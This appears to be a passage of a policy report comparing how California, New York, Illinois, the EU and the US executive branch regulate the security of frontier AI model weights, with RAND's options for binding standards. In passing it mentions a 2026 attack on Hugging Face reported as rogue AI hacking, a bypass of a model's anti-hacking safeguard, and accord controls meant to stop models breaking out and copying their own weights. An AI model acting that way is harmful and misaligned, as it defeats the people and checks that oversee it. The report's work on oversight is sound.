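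The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it. The duty also ends if the company publishes the weights. The Act itself may have a gap that is harder to justify. It regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself might argue that the Act does not apply to it yet. The American laws avoid this gap because their wording covers unreleased weights.

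Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, so it has had the power to fine companies for only four months, and no fine for poor weight security appears to be public. Until there is a decision, companies have little guidance besides the Code.

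Incident reporting in the EU has a problem much like California's. Article 55(1)(c) requires companies to report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition focuses on harm that has already occurred, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure. The Code goes further and asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the legal duty depends too heavily on the Act's definition. The institute thinks the resulting legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package distribution service.

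### A theft by a foreign state

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue publishes a plan to protect its weights against criminals and disgruntled employees, and follows it. In 2028, when all four laws apply in full, a foreign intelligence service steals the company's best model and keeps it for its own use, and nobody is hurt.

California would have no case against the company, because the company published a plan and followed it. It would have to report the theft only if someone later died or was injured as a result. The Attorney General could sue the company for a misleading statement if it had told the public that its weights were safe from nation-states, but its plan said they were not.

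New York would probably reach the same result. Its office might have read the plan and noticed that it did not cover nation-states, but could not have fined the company for that. In Illinois, an auditor would have examined the company earlier that year and might well have found that it complied. The audit report could mention the theft or the missing protection if the auditor thought it relevant, which would give the company's customers some information.

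In the EU, the company could be fined up to 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. If it had signed the Code, it would have five days to report the theft. The Commission could then ask whether the company should have expected a state to attack a model this valuable. If so, a plan that covered only criminals and insiders was probably inadequate, even if the company followed it carefully.

A fine would be far from certain. The Commission must show that the company acted negligently or intentionally, and a theft does not by itself prove either, because even SL5 is meant to stop only most of the top operations by the most capable states. The company could also argue that its security matched that of its competitors, most of which, on the available evidence, could not stop a determined state either.

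Now suppose the company had promised to defend against nation-states and then skipped some of the measures. All three American states could penalise it for breaking its plan, by up to $1 million each for a first violation. It could owe money while a company with the same security that had promised less owed nothing. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise only what it is sure to achieve. Customers, staff and investors may push for stronger promises, but they can't easily compare redacted plans.

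The American penalties are also tiny compared with the cost of security. In the earlier calculation, a developer that raised its protection to the best level for society would spend an extra $230 million and save itself only $90 million, so a penalty would have to cost it more than $140 million to make the extra protection worthwhile. California could reach that sum only by proving over 140 separate violations. A $300 million EU fine would be large enough if the company thought it had at least a 47% chance of paying it in full.

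### What has happened under SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the July attack on Hugging Face was its first big test. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline applied here. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

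In August, OpenAI itself called for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This change suggests that some of the missing requirements would not be very costly for a leading company, though OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation.

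In the most direct accusation of a violation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is the sort of violation SB 53 can address. Outsiders could notice it because OpenAI had promised to publish the assessments. A watchdog group would have no way to check whether a company had kept a promise to store its weights in a certain way.

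California has also begun to investigate incidents involving OpenAI's models, including the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena on the company in late September. A subpoena is only a demand for information, so it doesn't mean that the state has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no penalty under that law appears to be public.

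Enforcement also takes staff. In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was still building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and much of its attention was on sexual images generated by xAI's chatbot. Protecting weights is a specialised subject, and it competes for staff with complaints from people already harmed.

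### Is a published plan a good place to start?

Supporters of the American approach say that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change in security threats gives this argument some support. A rule written in 2024 might have listed defences suited to human hackers, but by 2026 AI models could take over a fairly well-protected network for $168.

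*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks what they say. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives companies' reports, but the study also points out weaknesses. It says California needs better ways to evaluate companies' claims and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

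SB 53 produces little evidence about weight security. Companies can redact the details of their defences, and they don't have to submit those defences to an outside audit or tell the state about a theft that injures no one. Legislators who wait to learn from experience before setting a standard may therefore learn very little. Requiring companies to report every theft of frontier weights confidentially would address part of the problem without prescribing how they protect the weights.

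Americans for Responsible Innovation would give a federal agency the power to set and enforce standards, so the rules could change without a new law each time. This would do more to keep the rules from going out of date than to make up for officials' lack of knowledge. A word such as "adequate", which the EU uses, does not go out of date, but a company may not know what it requires until the Commission brings a case.

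A law that requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it still has some value. The major developers had already written such plans before SB 53, according to the statute, so the law mainly stops a company from quietly dropping its plan when competition increases. It can also make a developer that never had a plan write one. CSIS was surprised that a model law proposed by Anthropic in 2025 left out security measures for weights, when the other eight frameworks it compared included them. The state laws at least require every large developer to say something about weight security.

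### Who and what the laws leave out

The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law. But weights are often stored in other companies' data centres, and hackers have repeatedly reached their targets through suppliers. A developer's plan can require its cloud provider to take precautions, but if the provider doesn't, the state has no claim against it under these laws.

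A threshold based on computing power also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today (the American threshold) would need only 10²⁵ (the European one) in about 27 months. Legislators may have expected this, since SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department can't make those changes itself, so the legislature would have to act.

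State laws can affect companies well beyond the state. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Their reporting deadline would then be 72 hours instead of 15 days. Security would change little, because the three states' laws use nearly the same wording about weights.

The EU's duty could also affect security outside Europe. A developer that sells the same model in Europe and the United States has to protect every copy of the weights, since a thief who steals them from a server in Texas gets the model that European customers use. If the Commission decides that adequate security means protection against nation-states, American companies would have to provide it at home as well or stop offering their best models in Europe.

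## What has the US government done without new legislation?

While California, New York and Illinois passed laws, the federal government relied on existing presidential and agency powers. Two of its measures, a 2023 reporting requirement and a January 2025 export rule, dealt directly with protecting weights. The Trump administration dropped both within four months of taking office. Its 2026 measures are mostly about testing new models and deciding who may use them. None of those made public requires developers to protect their weights better.

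| Date | Measure | What it required about weights | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the government on how developers protect them | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 onwards | Testing agreements | Nothing that is public | Testing continues |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | A licence to send closed weights abroad, and security conditions for storing them there | Commerce dropped it in May 2025 |
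| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | In force, voluntary |
| June 5, 2026 | Memorandum NSPM-11 | Nothing, but it offers developers help with security | In force, voluntary |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A licence to give foreigners the models or access to them | Commerce withdrew them on June 30 |
| August 2026 | Review framework | Unknown, because the White House has not published it | In force, voluntary |
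| September 2026 | White House accord | Apparently nothing | In force, voluntary |

### A reporting duty and an export rule

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for their unreleased weights. That October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover who held the weights and which physical and digital defences protected them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over industry for national defence.

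Like California's later law, this required disclosure but set no minimum level of protection. But the companies would have reported to the government rather than the public, so they would have had less reason to leave out details. Officials could also have compared developers' defences, which nobody outside the companies can do now. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Donald Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on his first day, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026).

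In its last week, the Biden administration also issued an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It mostly covered chips, but also the weights of closed models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or close allies. The rule set security conditions for storing the weights abroad.

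Those conditions were probably the closest the federal government has come to a binding standard for weight security. They would have left a large gap, because the rule did not cover how companies guarded their weights in the United States, and a thief needs only one copy. No company had to meet the conditions, because Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

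### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

In August 2024, the body now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept and expanded this arrangement. In May 2026, NIST announced that the government would evaluate cutting-edge models before the public could use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. These evaluations test what a model can do and what harm it might cause, so a model could pass all of them even if its weights were poorly secured.

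The cause of the reversal was a new class of models that are very good at finding software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) singles out Mythos, the model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a process with three steps:

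1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

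The order's statement of policy mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order does not call on developers to protect their weights. Its main security condition requires the government to guard the models it receives against hackers and its own insiders. This is sensible because every additional copy or account gives a thief another way in. The order also identifies the models whose theft would be most dangerous to other people's computers. It could have called for stronger protection of those models, even if only voluntary, but it calls only for early access.

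### An offer of help to willing companies

Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It has received less attention than the order but has more to do with weight security. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The help may include:

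- intelligence about attackers
- joint exercises in which government experts attack a company's systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres

This is close to the help that RAND and Gekker et al. thought companies would need to reach SL5. The memorandum does not mention weights by name, but each of these measures would make them harder to steal. But companies can decline the help, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The agencies had until October 3 to develop the partnerships but do not have to announce them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies have accepted or how much help they have received.

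The memorandum also requires agencies to write baseline security practices for the AI systems they use. Agencies could extend these practices to their suppliers through contracts, which would bind developers without a new law, but only those that want to sell to the military and intelligence agencies. IFP (2026), the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, was still recommending guidelines for protecting weights from theft, and wanted to test them in a government facility.

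### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that stopped both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

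The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access to them anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

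The government said it was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. It believed someone had found a way past the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

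The government lifted the licence requirements in two steps. On June 26, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that neither model needed a licence any longer, although S&P Global (2026) later described the reversal as partial.

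The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. But customers use a closed model over the internet, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

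### Did the controls protect weights?

The 2025 rule had already put closed model weights under export control, although companies never had to comply with it, so the June letter was not quite the first use of such controls on weights, as some people describe it. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce did two new things in June: it treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it treated access to the model as an export. An expert told Reuters that the department had also never before used this power under the 2018 law.

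The letter did very little to protect weights from theft. It would have stopped Anthropic from sending the files abroad without a licence, but it did not require the company to store them more safely. A spy who could have copied the weights on June 11 could probably still have copied them on June 13. The spy also would not have needed the trick that worried the government, because the safeguards do not work on a stolen copy.

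In the earlier formula, min(*H*, *T*, *R*), the letter raised *H*, the time a developer holds a model back, by 18 days. It barely changed *T*, the time until a thief gets the model. Even the increase in *H* may have helped little if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws.

The letter may have had some small side benefits. While the service was off, nobody could use its answers for distillation or probe it for a way to reach the weights. The letter also kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the models for two weeks, which reduced the number of potential insider threats. But the company may depend on some of those employees to run its defences.

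A control on the weights alone would have a firmer legal basis, because sending a file to another country is much more like an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet. Commerce could also attach security conditions to its licences, as the 2025 rule would have done. Such conditions are one way the executive could set a security standard under existing law, although they would be awkward to apply to weights that never leave the United States.

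### A review framework that few people can read

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review process, and they finished on time, on August 1. The White House then briefed a group of leading companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to share the details with anyone else. The Semafor article *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

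The framework might contain advice on protecting weights, or even a condition that developers protect them. If so, the public cannot check it, and developers outside the selected group cannot follow it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. There is less reason to keep secret the general rules about who should submit a model, what happens next and how both sides must guard it.

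Smaller companies that had not seen the framework also complained that they had to decide whether to join it while larger rivals could already plan their releases around it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, calls the arrangement an "ad-hoc review regime" and thinks the public has little basis for an informed opinion about it.

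### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the same day.) The terms take up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

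1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
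4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

None of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes protecting weights from theft. The closest is the part of the first layer on hacking, which would cover a model that broke out and copied its own weights but not a foreign spy who copied them. The companies' 2023 promises to Biden were better on this point because they explicitly mentioned weights, but the accord is stronger on checking because it calls for an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could also review weight security if the company included it among its controls.

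The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and weight security would be an obvious subject for those meetings. The accord creates no legal requirement, but its text allows for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

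Ten days before the accord, Trump promised to create an "AI Force" to look out for the bad aspects of AI, and likened it to the Space Force, a branch of the military. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) noted that its task was unclear and that a new military branch would need an act of Congress. On October 4, Trump instead announced a task force, now named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the co-leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

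The task force's members could help with weight security. Clayton oversees the agencies that know most about foreign hackers, and the Federal Trade Commission helps enforce the antitrust laws that make companies nervous about cooperating. But the task force's announced purpose is to coordinate policy and keep the United States ahead in AI, and it does not appear to have published any requirement for developers since the announcement.

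### Do voluntary schemes bind anyone?

Some critics say these schemes bind nobody because they are voluntary. Executive Order 14409 has no penalty for a developer that declines to share its model, and the accord leaves companies to police themselves. In the game between two developers, a promise without a penalty doesn't change the scores, so each company still does better with lax security.

Companies have some reasons to keep their word. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that takes part in the reviews has a better chance of winning government contracts and being chosen as a trusted partner. If a company writes the accord's controls into the plan that California requires it to publish, the state can penalise it for not following them. But nothing obliges a company to include them, and the rewards go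 to developers that share their models, regardless of how well they guard the weights.

Other critics think these schemes are voluntary in name only, because the government can punish a refusal by other means. The strongest evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls and licences. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next company come forward. Although the June order rules out a mandatory licence, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

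The government also has other means of pressure. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, highlights this clause. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. On June 26, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that the government barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. A request made two weeks after the letter to Anthropic would have been hard to refuse.

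This pressure has limits. Ending a contract has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government. The export controls lasted only 18 days and led to a lawsuit, so officials may hesitate to use them again. The June letter was also a poor way to encourage cooperation because, according to Reuters, Anthropic had already cooperated by letting the government test Fable 5 and receiving approval before releasing it.

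Both criticisms are partly right, but about different things. The government has enough power to make a developer delay a release or limit who can use a model, regardless of the order's wording on licences. It does not seem to have used that power to make anyone guard weights better, so the first criticism is more accurate on weight security.

### The worry about arbitrary power

If the government can stop a product with a private letter, how it decides to send one matters. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. He said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that this kind of work was CAISI's responsibility. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top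 AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that the letter included no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the decision was related to the earlier blacklisting. There may have been a good technical reason, but outsiders could not tell, and a company in Anthropic's position could not know what to fix. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary) suspect that passing such a process depends at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone equally.

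Arbitrary power is unfair, and it also weakens companies' incentive to be careful. Suppose the government in the earlier game can impose a 10-point penalty, and it penalizes 50% of lax companies and 45% of strict ones. Being strict then lowers a company's average penalty by only half a point, so both companies stay lax. If the government instead penalized a quarter of lax companies and no strict ones, being strict would lower the average penalty by 2.5 points, which is enough to make both companies strict. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why harsher enforcement can achieve less than milder, more predictable enforcement.

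Fear of arbitrary treatment can also make companies secretive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discovered dangerous biological abilities in a new model might be reluctant to tell the government. Similarly, a developer that finds signs of a foreign intruder near its weights needs the NSA's help quickly, but may hesitate to ask if it thinks another department might shut down its best product in response.

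The main argument for executive discretion is speed. AI models' hacking abilities improved greatly within a few months in 2026, and agencies usually take longer than that to write a rule. Some of the evidence may also be classified. Kessler disagreed that more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected further rules on the release of frontier models. Even Leicht and Phillips-Robins wanted the executive to act before Congress, because they thought a major AI law was unlikely in 2026 and that serious harm might occur before one passed.

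The executive branch could make its decisions less arbitrary without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish a control specifying which technical features of a model cause concern, so that every developer could tell whether its models are affected. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews at CAISI, which has more AI expertise and better relations with the companies than most other agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, also wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned".

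*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns instead that arguments about access to the newest models can distract from basic security, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. These measures also help protect weights from theft. A civilian agency with published rules would be fairer than a private letter, but it would do nothing to prevent theft unless the rules covered how companies store their weights as well as who can use their models.

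On the day Anthropic switched off its models, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Commerce can publish its criteria and explain its decisions, but only Congress can create a statutory process.

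## How would a binding security standard work?

A binding standard would require certain developers to protect their weights to a stated level, even if they would rather commit to less. Other industries whose security failures can hurt the public have worked under similar rules for decades. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how those rules have worked and sketches what a version for AI might look like.

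Mitch and colleagues say they studied seven American regimes, though their table lists eight. These cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. They also read the research literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. There is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, so they could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, and their findings are mostly about what makes firms comply.

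### What a compliance regime needs

A compliance regime consists of a body with authority, a set of requirements, a way to check whether firms meet them, and penalties for firms that don't. Mitch and colleagues found these four elements in every case they studied, and firms complied less when one of them was weak.

The body in charge needs enough staff and the legal power to enforce the standard. After a blackout in 1965, the American electricity industry set up a council to promote reliability, but its standards were voluntary and some companies did not fully follow them. Congress did not give the council the power to penalise those companies until 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

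A binding standard can require particular controls, such as encrypting the weights, or a result, such as keeping criminals from copying them. It can also set stricter requirements for firms that pose more risk.

Compliance can be checked through site inspections, outside audits of documents, and software that scans for weaknesses. Firms can also attest to their own compliance, but this has worked badly. The US Defense Department at first let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample of contractors in 2019, they found some without even multifactor authentication, which RAND lists at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

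Penalties include fines, the loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity. Officials in most of the regimes use them sparingly and give a firm the chance to fix the problem first.

### Chemical plants, reactors and health records

The federal rules for chemical plants applied to sites that held more than a set amount of dangerous chemicals that someone might steal or blow up. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site. The rules set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling who could enter, and let each site choose how to meet them. Each site assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan. Government inspectors then reviewed the plan, visited the site and often helped improve its defences. Sites also had to screen people against a terrorist watchlist, and this screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

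That is some evidence of a benefit. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2018 that officials running the chemical programme scored the protective measures sites had adopted but did not measure how much less vulnerable the sites had become. A later GAO review, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that officials had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so officials could no longer enforce its rules.

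In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system that held the sites' security plans, though the agency in charge found no evidence that they had copied anything. A regulator that collected the security plans of every frontier developer would be an attractive target, and would have to protect those plans about as well as the developers protect their weights.

Nuclear plants face much stricter rules. A company cannot run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can suspend or revoke it. The commission describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and a mock attack force tests the guards at least once every three years. Operators must report security events, and the commission sends more inspectors to plants where serious problems recur.

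The mock attacks come closer to measuring security than anything in the chemical programme, because they test whether the guards can stop the attackers. In 2006 the GAO reported substantial improvements at the four plants it visited, such as new barriers, better detection equipment and more guards. It also found that the commission's staff had changed the description of the attackers after the industry objected to parts of it, which gave the impression that the industry's view of what was reasonable had influenced the official view of the threat.

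American nuclear plants, often cited as the model for strict AI rules, do not have to defend themselves against an attack by a foreign government, because that is the state's responsibility. A standard that required AI companies to keep out foreign intelligence services would in this respect be stricter than the rules for nuclear plants. This is an argument for giving developers government help along with the requirement.

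Firms may not comply with a binding standard if the regulator has too few people to enforce it, as happened in health care. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers more than a million doctors, hospitals, insurers and related firms. They must assess the risks to their patients' data and choose suitable protections. The health department at first relied mostly on firms' own assessments. When it audited 166 of them in 2016 and 2017, only 14% had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks. The department had just 60 investigators at one point, and their number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose.

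In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that the department's HIPAA audits had checked only 8 of the law's 180 requirements, and that none of those 8 concerned physical or technical safeguards. Breaches rose under HIPAA, but hospitals moved their records online during the same period and attackers improved, so the rise does not prove that the law failed. The audits could not have shown whether it worked, because they measured compliance with a few requirements rather than the security of the records.

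Frontier AI is much easier to regulate than health care in one respect, because there are perhaps a dozen companies to inspect. A small, expert staff could know each of them well.

### Four options and their ratings

Mitch and colleagues propose three possible regimes for AI and a fourth option without one. The table gives their ratings.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden |
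|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about hypothetical schemes and are not based on measurements. The report is also slightly inconsistent about them, since a later comparison describes the burden of industry certification as moderate.

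Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law covering every developer of high-risk models, including those that sell nothing to the government. This is the only option that applies to companies that don't want to take part.

Authorisation for federal use would need no new law. The White House would write security conditions into the rules for government purchasing, and accredited outside assessors would check that developers meet them. The conditions would depend on the data a model handles. A developer whose model processes personnel records would need something between SL1 and SL3, while one whose model analyses top secret intelligence would need SL5. Setting conditions this way makes sense for protecting the government's data and decisions, but it is poorly suited to preventing theft of the weights. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as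 dangerous if stolen, even if the government uses it only for personnel work. The top tier would also be empty for years, because no developer can reach SL5 yet.

Industry certification would rely on a consortium of developers. Its committees would write the standard, accredit auditors and settle disputes, and it would publish a list of certified models. The companies know their own systems better than officials do, so they might find cheaper controls that work as well. But a company could decline to join, and the members would be tempted to keep the standard low enough to attract others. The electricity council had the same problems for decades, even though its members needed each other to prevent blackouts and so were much more interdependent than AI companies are.

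In voluntary collaboration, the government and companies share technical standards, and the government gives companies intelligence about attackers, has its hackers test their defences, and helps them vet staff. The memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 already offers much of this to willing companies.

### One developer under government-enforced standards

Suppose Congress has passed the law, and a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In the scheme Mitch and colleagues describe, the regulator is an expanded CAISI with a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The developer would go through these steps.

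1. It registers the model through a secure website, stating the type of model, how much computing power the training took and where that came from.
2. The regulator puts the model in the highest of three risk tiers, because its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. The developer looks for weaknesses in its computers, buildings, staff procedures and suppliers. It then writes a security plan that explains how it will meet both the fixed controls and the required results.
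4. The regulator reviews the plan. If the plan is good enough, inspectors visit to compare it with what the company really does. They examine the buildings, interview security staff and executives, and watch how people carry out procedures.
5. Hackers from the NSA or from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, try to break in. They report what they find to the regulator, which recommends improvements.
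6. The developer reports any serious incident, such as unauthorised access or the copying of data, within 72 hours. It also sends in a summary of lesser incidents every quarter.
7. If an inspection finds a fault, the developer gets a plan with deadlines, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one, and discusses its progress with the regulator every month.
8. If it misses the deadlines, the regulator can fine it, publish its name, and in the worst cases stop it from training or releasing frontier models until it has fixed the problem.

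Employees could also report violations in confidence, and the company could not punish them for it.

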